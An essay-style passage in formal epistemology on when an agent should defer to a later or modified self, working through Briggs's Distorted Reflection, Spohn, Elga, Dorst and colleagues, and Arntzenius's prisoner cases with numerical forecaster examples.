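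Reflection doesn't require her to expect the same fate as her colleagues, since she might have reason to think her laboratory is better than theirs. Briggs argues that once she raises her credence that she will come to doubt the hypothesis, she must lower her credence in the hypothesis. There may also be practical reasons to be more confident than the evidence supports, for instance if a career in science requires it, but these are not reasons to think the hypothesis is true.

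Whether Reflection holds for her depends on the details of her case. If she expects to overreact to some misleading result, she is in the same position as someone about to talk to Persi. If she expects to become certain of something false, her case is like the version of LSQ with the voice from the clouds. An unwelcome change of mind, even a predictable one, is not in itself a reason to distrust the later self.

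### A change of standards

Briggs's own example is the closest of the six to retraining. You are deciding whether to join the PhD programme at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, who think, roughly, that people may choose to believe some things. You are agnostic about God's existence, but 0.90 confident that immersion there would make you a theist. Reflection requires your current credence in God's existence to be 0.90 on the supposition that your later credence will be 0.90. Briggs objects that you shouldn't treat your enrolment as evidence that God exists.

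The student will change her mind about what counts as a good reason, though nobody will drug her or erase her memories, and she will probably be able to defend her new belief. Whether she should defer to the graduate she may become depends on what the university does to its students, and Briggs offers three readings of that.

On the first reading, the university will ruin her epistemic standards. She expects to stop conditionalizing on true evidence, and the case is like LSQ. On the second, it will only educate her. She may have been bad at gathering evidence about God, and the university will attune her to a new, more sentimental kind. She then meets both conditions and should obey Reflection, as the small-town scientist should. On the third, mixed reading, the university might give her access to sentimental evidence but lead her to overvalue it slightly, or she might be unsure whether it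 will improve or corrupt her. In either case she violates condition (i), so Qualified Reflection doesn't require her to defer.

Suppose the applicant's credence in God's existence is 0.5, and students who come to feel God's presence graduate with a credence of 0.9. If she now thinks the feeling is nine times as likely if God exists, her own credence in God given the feeling is already 0.9, and the graduate will have learned something. If she thinks the feeling is equally likely either way, it should leave her credence at 0.5, and the university will have corrupted her. If she thinks it is twice as likely if God exists, it supports a credence of two thirds, and the graduate will be overvaluing real evidence.

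The educational reading covers fewer cases than it seems to. The applicant in that version already regards the feeling as strong evidence and just hasn't had it. A student who gives such feelings no weight today but will give them a lot in a year fails condition (i), even if the new weighting is better. Briggs admits that the account can't accommodate every version of this reading, and excludes an education that would justifiably lead the applicant to question conditionalization. The account also seems to exclude any real change of standards. A student whose standards will change might still have good reason to defer to the graduate she will become, for example if she thinks the professors are better judges of evidence than she is, but the proof of Qualified Reflection doesn't provide that reason.

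Her own forecast also counts against the educational reading. If she is 0.90 confident that enrolling will leave her with a credence of 0.90 in God's existence, her expected later credence is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even if she ends up at zero otherwise. Given that she enrols and that enrolling is no evidence about God, Reflection would require her credence to be at least 0.81 already. An agnostic at 0.5 can regard the programme as pure education only if she thinks the chance of that conversion is at most about 56 per cent. Someone who can predict which way a course will push her, and hasn't already moved that way, doesn't regard it purely as a way of learning.

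This test also applies to a choice between possible changes. *Superconditioning* considers an agent who might go through any of several changes, each with its own set of possible later credences. It shows that a single enlarged model can represent all of them as conditionalization if and only if her prior is a weighted average of the credences in each set. An applicant at 0.5 could regard one university that leaves people at 0.9 or 0.1, and another that leaves them at 0.7 or 0.3, as two ways of learning. She could not include a third whose graduates all end up at 0.8 or 0.9. Passing the test doesn't prove much, however, since the hypnotist who tosses a coin passes it too.

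### Retraining on data and replacing a prior

The difference between the readings applies to retraining in general. Suppose a forecaster is about to move to a stretch of coast she doesn't know. She thinks it equally likely that rain falls there on 30% of days or on 70%, so her credence in rain on her first day is 0.5. Before she starts, her new employer will put her through a programme that may raise that credence to 0.7.

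In one version, the retraining programme consists of long and accurate weather records. If they show rain on seven days in ten, her credence in rain will become 0.7, which is already her credence conditional on such records. This kind of retraining is learning, and she should defer to its result. This holds even if she later forgets the individual records, as long as her credence remains the one they support.

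In another version, the employer sets every forecaster's prior for rain at 0.7, whatever the records show, because people complain when they get wet without warning. Her future 0.7 then carries no information about the coast, so even supposing she will have it, she should still give rain a probability of 0.5 today.

Retraining on true data does not always count as learning. Suppose the employer will show her only genuine records from the wettest months, as he would have done on any coast, and she will take them to be typical. She will learn only truths and still go wrong, much as she would with Persi. Her present credence in rain, conditional on being shown wet months by an employer who always picks them, is 0.5. For retraining to count as learning, she must also respond to the data as her present self would, taking into account what she now knows about who selected them.

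This standard is the agent's own, and it can be a poor one. If the forecaster is badly wrong about the climate, replacing her prior might make her far more accurate. An outsider would then call the change an improvement, but she could see it only as tampering unless she had reason to think that whoever chose the new prior knew the coast. If she has such a reason, she should give weight to the new credence because she now thinks that what she will believe depends on what is true, which is also why she would trust the genie's drug.

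### Deferring to an earlier self

So far these cases say when an agent may disregard her later self. They leave open what that later self should do. Spohn's answer is to turn Reflection around. If a change has been for the worse, the later self should defer to the earlier one. For a single proposition, his backward-looking principle comes to

Cr1(A | Cr0(A) = r) = r.

A week after the spaghetti dinner, your credence that you ate spaghetti is 0.10. If you then find a note, written at the table, showing that you were certain of it, you should become certain again. Without a note you can only guess what you believed, but the guess has to fit your present opinion. You know that at dinner you must have been certain either that you were eating spaghetti or that you weren't, so your credence that you were certain of spaghetti should be 0.10, since 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10. The traveller in Shangri-La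 could likewise recover her certainty if a guardian had recorded what she believed on the road. Spohn sees this principle behind museums, archives and the invention of writing.

Spohn then joins the two principles into one, which he calls the full reflection principle. According to it, supposing that you have certain credences at some other time, you should adopt either those or your present ones, whichever are superior. If your later self has learned something, you should adopt its credences, as van Fraassen's principle requires, but if it has taken LSQ, you should keep your present ones. Looking back, you should defer to your earlier self if you have forgotten something since then, but not if you have learned something. The forward-looking and backward-looking halves can't both apply to the same two selves unless nothing has changed between them, because each self would have to adopt the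 other's opinion.

The agent herself judges which state is superior. Spohn allows further argument about whether she judges well, but keeps it separate from the principle. Relying on her judgment works well enough for forgetting, because people generally know that they forget. It works less well for a replaced prior. The William James applicant may think the course will corrupt her, while the graduate thinks the applicant couldn't yet recognize good evidence. Each regards her own state as superior, so the full principle allows each to keep her own opinion. A modified copy will defer to its original only if it recognizes that the modification made it worse, and a changed prior may prevent it from recognizing this.

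### Changes for better and worse at once

The full principle is complete only if every change is favourable or unfavourable. Spohn calls this the no-neutrality condition and accepts it, though he says his argument for it is not conclusive. Someone might think today that they will be in good health next year, and think tomorrow, after a night's sleep and no new information, that they won't. Spohn finds it odd to be indifferent to such a change, since a change without a good reason must look arbitrary and therefore unfavourable. He also suggests a deeper reason for the condition, that beliefs are judged by a single standard, truth, and so can be compared on only one scale.

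Pettigrew's example of a person who moves between two reasonable opinions, a more extreme one in the evening and a milder one in the morning, raises a difficulty for this argument. At both times the coming change looks arbitrary to her, so the opinion she currently holds counts as superior. She can avoid contradiction by treating "superior" as relative to the time at which she judges, but then the word only picks out the opinion she holds at that time. Someone who believes, as Hedden does, that any body of evidence supports exactly one opinion could say that at least one of the two is wrong. Spohn doesn't assume this, and thinks that those who do have yet to show which opinion the evidence supports.

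A change that improves some beliefs and spoils others is a harder test. In Spohn's example, you learn that you have a date with the president next Friday but forget that you have already agreed to meet the vice-president at the same time. Suppose today you are certain of the vice-president's appointment and have a credence of 0.2 that the president will invite you. By Thursday you will be certain of the president's invitation but have a credence of only 0.1 in the vice-president's appointment. Your credence that you have a clash on Friday is therefore 0.2 now and will be 0.1 then. But if you learn today what Thursday's credences will be, you can infer that the president will invite you. You still remember the vice-president's appointment, so you should be certain of a clash. Neither today's credences nor Thursday's give that answer, so asking which set is superior doesn't help.

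The appeal to truth does not rank them either. Your credences in the two appointments have a total inaccuracy, measured by squared distance from the truth, of 0.64 today and 0.81 on Thursday, so the change looks unfavourable. If the president's appointment counts double, the totals are 1.28 and 0.81, and the change looks favourable. There may be one scale for each belief, but comparing whole states of opinion also requires a view about how much each belief matters.

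Spohn proposes treating a mixed change as two successive changes. If you first learn of the invitation and then forget the earlier appointment, you are certain of both in between, and deferring to that intermediate state gives the right answer. The same approach works for Persi, whose report first brings your credence to 0.95 and whose eloquence then brings it to its final value.

The order matters, though. If you forget first and learn afterwards, you are never certain of both appointments at once, and you should trust none of the states you pass through. Spohn says that you would then have to consider a state you will never be in, the one you would have reached by learning without forgetting. He leaves open how a general principle should handle this. A copy that receives a new prior and then studies accurate records raises the same problem, because the original would need to know what she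 would have concluded from those records with her prior unchanged.

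## What should an agent believe now if it expects to be modified?

A forecaster who expects someone to tamper with her prior tonight, in a way unrelated to the weather, has learned nothing about the weather and should keep her credence in rain at 0.5. It is harder to say how confident in rain she should be if she learns today what her later credence will be. Qualified Reflection doesn't help, because it applies only if she has no doubt about her later self. Briggs therefore adds Distorted Reflection, which starts from the later credence and subtracts a correction for how far she expects it to overshoot the evidence.

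### The correction

Take the forecaster who reads a quarter of negative signals as positive. There are two ways she might end up giving rain 0.8. With probability 0.5 the signal will be positive and she will read it correctly, and 0.8 is then what her evidence supports. With probability 0.125 it will be negative and she will misread it. The true signal supports only 0.2, so her credence will be 0.6 too high. Averaging over the 0.625 of probability in which she gives rain 0.8, the overshoot is

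(0 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.125) / 0.625 = 0.12.

Subtracting this from 0.8 leaves 0.68, the same figure that a direct calculation gives.

In Briggs's general definition, W1, W2, … Wm are the situations in which the agent's later credence in A is r. Each consists of one of the possible pieces of evidence being true, together with Cr1(A) = r. The expected overshoot is

D_r = Σ [r − Cr0(A | W)] × Cr0(W) / Cr0(Cr1(A) = r),

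with the sum running over these situations. Distorted Reflection is the rule

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r − D_r.

If the agent expects r to be too low for the evidence, D_r is negative and the rule raises the figure.

There is a separate D_r for each value of r, so an agent may have reason to trust some of her possible later opinions and not others. In Briggs's example, she is considering a scientific hypothesis that is hard to verify. If she believes it to degree 0.45 tomorrow, she may well have responded sensibly to something she observed, but if she is certain of it, she has more likely made a mistake. She can then follow ordinary Reflection for 0.45 while discounting certainty.

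### Is the rule empty?

Distorted Reflection follows from the probability calculus alone. Multiplying out the bracket splits D_r into two parts. One is r × Σ Cr0(W) / Cr0(Cr1(A) = r). Since the situations W don't overlap and together cover every way of arriving at r, the two probabilities cancel and leave r. The other part, which is subtracted, is Σ Cr0(A | W) × Cr0(W) / Cr0(Cr1(A) = r), and by the law of total probability this is just Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r). So

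D_r = r − Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r),

and the rule comes down to the claim that Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) equals r minus the difference between r and itself.

Briggs argues that this rule can give advice even though nobody with coherent credences could break it, because it is useful in roughly the way Bayes's theorem is. That theorem is also a trivial consequence of the definition of conditional credence, but a doctor can use it to work out how likely a disease is from the error rates of a test. Similarly, the forecaster may have no idea how to respond to the news that tomorrow she will give rain a credence of 0.8, but she can use the formula to work it out from what she knows about how reliable the instrument is and how often she misreads it.

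I think this is a good defence of the rule's usefulness, but it doesn't show that the rule restricts which opinions can be used as inputs. Someone who thinks that LSQ enables people to fly can put that opinion into the formula, and it will return a high credence in flying.

Briggs mentions a shortcut that makes the inputs easier to find. Usually the agent's later opinion has no bearing on A once the evidence is fixed, so she can replace Cr0(A | W) with Cr0(A | B), her present credence in A given the evidence B that forms part of W. The shortcut fails if the later opinion provides information about A that B doesn't. For example, the hypnotist who secretly consults a weather instrument leaves the forecaster with a credence of 0.9 and no evidence she can name. By the shortcut, 0.9 is too high by 0.4, but the credence indicates what the instrument showed, so D_0.9 is zero.

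### The flying drug and the magician

LSQ is a drug that makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly. Briggs first supposes that no evidence you might receive would justify such confidence and that the later belief has no bearing on whether you can fly. Every term in the sum is then 0.99 minus your present credence that you can fly, so D equals that difference. Subtracting D from 0.99 gives your present credence, so you should ignore the later belief.

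The answer is less simple if the belief might be justified. Suppose God might announce from the clouds that you can fly, and that LSQ works by making you believe that he has. You give flying 0.99 if the announcement is real and 0.001 otherwise. On Briggs's assumptions the overshoot is

D = 0.989 × Cr0(drug and no announcement) / [Cr0(drug and no announcement) + Cr0(announcement)].

Suppose the announcement has probability 0.001, independently of the drug. If you are certain to take LSQ, D is about 0.988 and the right credence is about 0.002, the same as before. If the chance that you take it is also 0.001, D is about 0.494 and the right credence is about 0.5. The news that you will believe you can fly is then good evidence that you can, because the drug is no more likely than the miracle to be the explanation.

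If Persi, the eloquent magician, reports heads, you will be certain of heads, but his report supports a credence of only 0.95. D is therefore 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and your credence in heads, supposing you will be certain of it, should be 0.95. In the version where Persi speaks quickly when he is guessing, you have a 0.45 chance of hearing a slow report of heads, which supports certainty, and a 0.05 chance of hearing a quick one, which supports only 0.5. The average overshoot is still (0 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.05, so a 10% chance of overshooting by 0.5 requires the same correction as a certain overshoot of 0.05.

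### A known change of prior

None of Briggs's examples involves a later self that reasons perfectly from a prior that someone has tampered with. This invented case applies the rule to such a self. Tonight, someone will multiply the forecaster's prior odds on rain by 4. She knows this and knows that the change has nothing to do with the weather. Her memory and her view of the instrument will stay the same, and she will conditionalize correctly on the signal.

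The tampering raises her prior credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.8, which raises her odds from 1:1 to 4:1. A positive signal is four times as likely if rain is coming as if it isn't (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds on rain by 4, and a negative signal divides them by 4. After a positive signal her odds will be 16:1, a credence of 16/17, or about 0.94. After a negative signal they will be 1:1, a credence of 0.5.

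She now considers the two signals equally likely, so her expected later credence is

0.5 × 16/17 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.72.

Plain Reflection requires her to assign rain a probability of 0.72 today. That can't be right, since all she has learned is that someone intends to interfere with her.

Her later credence is still informative because it shows which signal she will have seen. If it is 16/17, the signal is positive, and she should now give rain 0.8. If it is 0.5, the signal is negative, and she should give rain 0.2. She can't subtract the same amount in both cases, since the corrections are 16/17 − 0.8 ≈ 0.14 and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Weighting the corrected credences equally gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, her present credence in rain.

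A quicker way to undo the change is to divide the later odds by 4. Odds of 16 to 1 become 4 to 1, and even odds become 1 to 4. This would work even if the later self were going to study evidence the original couldn't list in advance, as long as it weighed each piece of evidence as she would. So even after a severe modification, the original can learn almost as much from the later self, provided she knows exactly what the modification is.

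### A modification that may not happen

Now suppose that the tampering would multiply her prior odds by 16 but might not happen, and that whether it happens is independent of both the rain and the signal. Without tampering, she will end up with a credence of 0.8 after a positive signal and 0.2 after a negative one, as before. With tampering, her odds will be 16 × 4 = 64 to 1 after a positive signal, a credence of about 0.985, and 16 / 4 = 4 to 1 after a negative one, a credence of 0.8.

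A later credence of 0.985 still gives away a positive signal, and 0.2 gives away a negative one. But 0.8 might come from an unmodified self who has seen a positive signal or from a modified self who has seen a negative one. Let the chance of modification be 25 per cent. The probability of no modification and a positive signal is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and there 0.8 is correct. The probability of modification and a negative signal is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and there 0.8 is too high by 0.6. Together they have probability 0.5, so

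D_0.8 = (0 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.125) / 0.5 = 0.15,

and her credence in rain, supposing she will later give it 0.8, should be 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65.

If the chance of modification is 50 per cent, the two explanations for a later credence of 0.8 have probability 0.25 each. The correction, D_0.8, is 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.3, which returns her credence in rain to 0.5. A later credence of 0.8 is equally likely after either signal, so it gives her no evidence about rain. For any chance of modification in this example, D_0.8 = 0.6 × that chance.

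| Chance of modification | D_0.8 | Right credence in rain, supposing a later credence of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.794 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Qualified Reflection no longer applies to the forecaster if there is even a one per cent chance of interference, but that chance changes the right credence by less than 0.01. As Briggs wanted, an agent who is nearly certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence should come close to obeying Reflection.

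The assumption of independence matters a good deal. The overall chance of tampering is still 25 per cent if the culprit acts on half of the negative signals and none of the positive ones. She then has a 0.5 probability of reaching a credence of 0.8 through a positive signal, and a 0.25 probability of reaching it through a doctored response to a negative one. The correction is 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.2, so the right credence is 0.6. If he acts on half of the positive signals instead, she is just as likely to be modified, but 0.8 can come only from an undoctored positive signal, so she should take it at face value.

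### Errors that cancel out

An agent who expects to make mistakes might still hope that they will balance out. In "Reflections on Reflection" (1994), Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe a mildly idealized person called Rational Joe, whose case Briggs discusses. Joe sometimes gives his evidence too much or too little weight. He corrects these errors when he notices them, and his expected overestimate equals his expected underestimate. Green and Hitchcock conclude that he obeys Reflection.

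In Distorted Reflection, the positive and negative terms in D_r can add up to zero. If a later credence of 0.8 is equally likely to come from evidence that supports 0.7 or 0.9, Joe should accept the 0.8 without correction. Briggs calls this something of a lucky coincidence. Joe agrees with his later self because he has no useful information about how it will go wrong, not because he trusts its judgment.

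The errors have to cancel at each value of r, though, and a lack of overall bias doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone multiplies or divides the forecaster's prior odds by 4, so the tampering is as likely to raise her credence as to lower it. A later credence of 0.5 could come from a raised prior and a negative signal or from a lowered prior and a positive signal. These are equally likely, so the errors cancel and she should accept the 0.5. But she can reach 16/17 only with a raised prior and a positive signal, and the signal supports only 0.8. She can reach 1/17 only with a lowered prior and a negative signal, which supports 0.2. Her extreme credences will therefore be exaggerated even though she expects no error on average, because upward errors are more common among high credences and downward errors among low ones.

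Briggs also objects to treating Rational Joe as a model for other people, because most of us know of faults in our reasoning that we can't correct. If we imitated Joe's confidence, we would be like an ordinary person adopting an angel's policy of never apologizing.

### Trusting memory and trusting judgment

D_r covers everything that might be wrong with a later credence. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, separates two of these faults. When you defer to a weather forecaster, you defer both to her information and to her judgment, which is how she forms opinions from that information. If she is drunk, her judgment is suspect. If you have secretly been seeding the clouds, her judgment may be fine, but she lacks a fact that you have.

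When only the information is lacking, Elga recommends treating the adviser as a "guru". You adopt the opinion she would have if she were given your extra information. For a later self, where c is a particular credence function you might come to have and X is what you know now but won't know then, the rule is

Cr0(A | Cr1 = c) = c(A | X).

Elga applies this to someone who had sushi for breakfast and will forget it within a year. His later self will doubt that he had sushi, but would be confident of it conditional on his having a vivid memory of it now, so he should be confident now. Some philosophers had proposed that Reflection doesn't apply to expected forgetting. Elga objects that the later self's conditional credences should still constrain the present self's opinion.

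The guru rule also handles Spohn's troublesome example, in which you learn of an appointment with the president and forget a clashing one with the vice-president. On Thursday you are certain of the appointment with the president. Your Thursday credences, conditional on the appointment with the vice-president, also include certainty of a clash. The rule therefore gives the right answer in one step. You don't have to work out which change came first or which state is better overall.

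The rule gives the wrong answer for a doctored prior, because the judgment it tells you to accept is itself faulty. Telling the later self about the tampering may not help. If she thinks the tampering has nothing to do with the weather, her credence in rain given the tampering will still be 16/17.

Elga thinks it is rarely reasonable to defer completely to anyone's judgment. If a good forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, for example, you would conclude that she had gone mad. For partial deference, Elga proposes weighting your opinion and the adviser's by how likely you would have thought each of you to be right if you disagreed in these circumstances. He would have you make this estimate without relying on your own or the adviser's reasoning about the disputed question.

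In Elga's argument for this, you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you start out thinking that your friend is as good a judge as you are. If you were entitled to be 70 per cent confident that you were right each time you disagreed, you would end up confident that you were the better judge, without ever checking who had won. Elga finds this absurd. The same reasoning would stop you from preferring your present opinion to your later one merely because you hold it now.

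The forecaster may still have independent grounds for preferring her current prior to the new one. She knows that someone chose the new prior without looking at the weather, and she would know this even if she set aside her beliefs about rain.

According to Elga, agreement on related questions is one of the main signs that someone will be right about a disputed one. Across ordinary changes of mind, a person's earlier and later selves agree about nearly everything, so each should give the other's opinions considerable weight. After a religious conversion or a scientific revolution, they agree about much less, and Elga allows that distrust between them may then be inevitable.

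This seems right about what the earlier self can reasonably believe, but agreement on neighbouring questions is an awkward guide to which modified copies to trust. Someone can tamper with a single prior and leave the copy agreeing with the original about everything else, while a thorough improvement in the copy's reasoning may change hundreds of its opinions. The original can avoid trusting the wrong copy by knowing how each change came about.

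### Is it enough for beliefs to improve?

Evnine (2007) takes a more optimistic view in *Personhood and future belief*, arguing that people's beliefs generally improve over time, that persons must know this, and that it is therefore rational to treat one's future selves as experts. Briggs holds that Reflection requires knowing that one's beliefs will improve, and counts conditionalizing on true evidence as one way of meeting this condition.

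Improvement on its own doesn't justify full deference. The forecaster whose prior odds will be multiplied by 4 can expect to become more accurate. Her present credence of 0.5 has a squared inaccuracy of 0.25 whatever the weather does. After a positive signal she will be at 16/17, and her expected inaccuracy by her present lights is

0.8 × (1/17)² + 0.2 × (16/17)² ≈ 0.18.

After a negative signal, her credence will be 0.5, with an inaccuracy of 0.25. The average inaccuracy is about 0.215, which is better than 0.25 because the signal helps her more than the tampering harms her. Adopting the later credences would still be a mistake, since correcting them to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the expected inaccuracy to 0.16.

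A general tendency to improve is also weak evidence about the effect of a particular intervention. People's beliefs may get better over most years of their lives and still get worse on the night they take LSQ.

### Letting the later self decide

An agent might be willing to act on a later self's opinions without being willing to copy them. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues build an account of deference on this idea in *Deference Done Better* (2021). On their account, you defer to an expert when you would rather have any decision made with the expert's probabilities than make it now with your own. They call this condition Value and compare it to giving someone power of attorney.

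The word "any" makes this condition demanding. Suppose the forecaster can let her doctored later self, whose odds are multiplied by 4, decide whether to take a bet that wins $1 if it rains and loses $3 if it doesn't. At her current probability of 0.5, the forecaster would refuse the bet. Her later self will refuse it after a negative signal but accept it after a positive one. Given a positive signal, the forecaster's current probability of rain is 0.8, so she values the bet at 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = $0.20, and handing over the decision is worth $0.10 on average. If the possible loss is $8, the later self will still accept after a positive signal, because her probability of rain is then 16/17, but the forecaster now values the bet at 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $8 = −$0.80. Handing over this decision costs $0.40 on average, so the forecaster doesn't defer to her later self in the required sense.

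For decisions that depend only on whether A is true, there is a simple test. For every threshold t, your credence in A must be at least t supposing the expert's is at least t, and at most t supposing the expert's is at most t. *Local Trust*, an online essay based on the paper, shows how this differs from Reflection using a forecaster, Alice, who may give rain 100, 75, 25 or 0 per cent. When she says 75 per cent, you think the right figure is 70, so Reflection fails. But supposing only that she says *at least* 75 per cent, your credence is 75 per cent, because this includes the cases where she says 100 per cent, which raise the average. You would let Alice decide about any bet on rain rather than decide without her, though you would do better still by hearing her forecast and correcting it.

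A modified self can pass the same test. Suppose the modification makes the forecaster cautious, so that she moves only to 0.7 after a positive signal and 0.3 after a negative one. Reflection fails, because if she supposes that her later credence is 0.7, her credence in rain now should be 0.8. The threshold conditions still hold, because she gives rain 0.8 supposing her later credence is at least 0.7, and 0.2 supposing it is at most 0.3. The cautious self will miss some good bets, but it won't do worse on any bet about rain than the original would without the signal.

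The test is stricter about exaggeration than about caution. At the highest credence the later self might reach, there are no higher ones to raise the average, so that credence must not be too high for the evidence. The self that will be certain of whatever Persi reports fails because its credence will be 1 when the evidence supports only 0.95. The forecaster with a one per cent chance of having her odds multiplied by 16 also fails, because she might end up at 0.985 on evidence that supports 0.8. Even an unlikely modification can therefore rule out trust in this sense, whereas the correction in Distorted Reflection grows gradually with the risk.

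The extra tolerance also depends on the original deferring only on certain questions. Dorst and colleagues note that if an expert is certain of her own opinions, deferring to her on *every* question amounts to Reflection again. For example, suppose a ticket costs $0.75, pays $1 if it rains, and is refunded unless the cautious later self gives rain 0.7. The original wants to buy it, because under that condition she gives rain 0.8. The later self, at 0.7, would turn it down. The original would rather make this decision herself, because it depends on the later self's opinions as well as on the weather.

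### A later self unsure of its own opinions

A modified copy may not know its own credences, in which case Reflection can't hold for every proposition. On the supposition that the copy has a certain set of credences, you are certain that it has them, but the copy isn't. A popular repair, which Dorst and colleagues call New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the copy would have if it learned what its credences were.

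They show that New Reflection is too permissive. In a version of their example, a copy has credence 0.2 in rain if it is going to rain and 0.8 if it isn't, and doesn't know which credence it has. If the copy learned that its credence was 0.2, it would infer that rain was coming, and so would the original. New Reflection therefore holds, even though anyone who acted on the copy's actual credence would bet the wrong way every time. Value rules this copy out. It would accept a copy that has credence 0.9 if rain is coming and 0.2 if it isn't, even though this copy is also unsure of its own credences. An original with credence 0.5 can see that the copy's credence will be closer to the truth than her own in either case.

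The threshold test needs strengthening to cover all decisions of this kind. In *Evidence*, Dorst proposed a version for propositions, including conditional ones, and conjectured that it was equivalent to Value. Dorst and colleagues later found a counterexample with three possibilities, to which the agent gives credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. She passes the test for every proposition. But the expert would always accept a bet that pays 29 in the first possibility, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, and by her own credences this bet is worth −0.26. The condition that does match Value, Total Trust, extends the test to estimates of any quantity, such as inches of rain. If you suppose that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate must be at least t too. They also prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own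 on every reasonable measure. The doctored forecaster doesn't meet this condition, because its improvement from 0.25 to 0.215 holds on squared distance but not on every other reasonable measure.

### What the agent has to know

According to Briggs, the agent can calculate D_r only if her credence in A is well defined in each situation W that would lead to the later credence r, and she knows what that credence is. Otherwise she can't tell how far r departs from what the evidence supports.

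The forecaster meets these conditions because her instrument gives only two signals and she knows exactly what the tampering would do. If she knew only that someone would raise her prior by some amount, a later credence of 0.9 might come from a positive signal and a modest rise or from a negative signal and a much larger rise. She would need a probability for each possible amount before she could correct that credence. She can avoid listing the evidence by dividing the odds by a known factor, but she must also be sure that the copy will weigh the evidence as she would.

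A later self that reasons better raises a different difficulty. Suppose the modification will enable the forecaster to interpret satellite images that now look like grey smears to her. Her credence in rain is 0.5 given any of the images, but only because she can't read them. If she used the shortcut and treated 0.5 as what the evidence supports, she would count all of the copy's skill as distortion. She needs her credence in rain given both the image and the copy's opinion of it, which depends on how good she thinks the copy will be. Elga leaves open how to judge this, and regards the assessment of advisers as a large problem with different answers in different subjects.

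A track record could supply what she can't work out. If the same procedure had already modified many forecasters, and it had rained on 52 of the 80 occasions when they gave rain a credence of 0.8, she could adopt 0.65 without knowing anything about the images or the change in their reasoning. She would then be using Distorted Reflection in reverse, inferring from the credence of 0.65 that D_0.8 is 0.15. This works only if her modification resembles theirs, and the first person to undergo a procedure has no such record.

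## Does it matter how the future time is picked out?

A later self's credence can need correcting even when nobody has tampered with that self. The forecaster in the previous section always knew what day it was. If a later self loses track of the time, the present self may have good reason not to defer to it, even if the later self has forgotten nothing and made no mistakes.

### The prisoner with two clocks

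Frank Arntzenius's 2003 article "Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection" includes a case he credits to John Collins. A prisoner has two clocks in his cell. Both run at the right speed, but clock A reads 6 p.m. and clock B reads 7 p.m. He knows that one of them is right and has credence 1/2 in each being right. Someone has tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, the light in his cell will go off at midnight, and if tails, it will stay on all night. His credence in heads is 1/2.

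At 11.30 p.m. the light will still be on, however the coin landed. If clock B is right, the clocks will read 10.30 and 11.30. Neither will have shown midnight, and his credence in heads will still be 1/2. If clock A is right, clock B will have shown midnight half an hour earlier without the light going off. He can then rule out the possibility that B is right and the coin landed heads. That leaves three equally likely possibilities, and the coin landed heads in only one of them, so his credence in heads will be 1/3. His expected credence at 11.30 is therefore

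1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12.

Reflection requires him to have that credence now. But he knows only that the coin is fair, so his credence should be 1/2.

The conditional form of the principle does no better. At 11.30 his credence in heads will be 1/3 only if clock A is right. Whether clock A is right has nothing to do with the coin, so supposing that his credence will be 1/3, he should still give heads 1/2 now. In Distorted Reflection's terms, the correction is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, although nothing has distorted his judgment. His later opinion about the clocks is an even worse guide. At 11.30 his credence that clock B is right will be 1/3 if A is right and 1/2 if B is right. So supposing that it will be 1/3, he should now be certain that clock B is wrong.

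In another of Arntzenius's stories the prisoner has no clock and must rely on his own sense of time. The arrangement with the coin and the light is much the same. By 11.30 he will have begun to wonder whether midnight has passed. Suppose that, leaving the light out of account, he would give this a credence of 0.4. The light would then still be on with probability 0.6 if the coin landed heads and with certainty if it landed tails, so his credence in heads will be

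(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375.

If he is sure in advance that he will have some doubt of this kind, he is sure that his credence in heads will be below 1/2 at 11.30.

### Does the prisoner fail to conditionalize?

Arntzenius thinks that the prisoner has no cognitive defect, but that his opinions change by something other than conditionalization, and that Reflection fails as a result. Beliefs about the present time do change in ways that conditionalization can't describe. Someone who is certain that it is January will later be certain that it is February, and conditionalizing never removes a certainty. Spohn's *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* therefore proposes two additional rules for how probabilities change through our inner sense of time.

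It is less clear that Collins's prisoner changes his mind about the *coin* in this way. If his credence in heads falls to 1/3, that is because he saw the light stay on when clock B showed midnight, and his original credence in heads given that observation was 1/3. *person moments make sense of anthropics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly denies that Arntzenius's cases require anyone to change beliefs except by conditionalizing.

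The problem at 11.30 is that his possible pieces of evidence overlap. By then he will either have seen the light stay on past midnight on clock B or have learned nothing useful yet, in which case the light may still stay on past that midnight later. The forecaster who didn't notice that her assistant hadn't phoned had the same problem, and like him, she conditionalized.

### Stopping times

In *Stopping to Reflect*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004) replied to Arntzenius that a rational agent need not conditionalize or satisfy Reflection. They also set out when Reflection can be expected to hold. The agent must never lose information, and she must be certain that she will conditionalize between now and the later time. She must also be certain either that the later time is a stopping time or that learning that it has arrived would not change her credence in A.

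A stopping time is a time specified so that the agent always knows whether it has arrived. The term comes from the theory of random processes, where it describes rules for when to quit. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, explains that the decision to stop at a given time must depend only on information available at that time. For someone who watches the weather, "the first rainy day of the month" is a stopping time, but "the last rainy day of the month" is not, because on the 20th she can't tell whether it will rain again.

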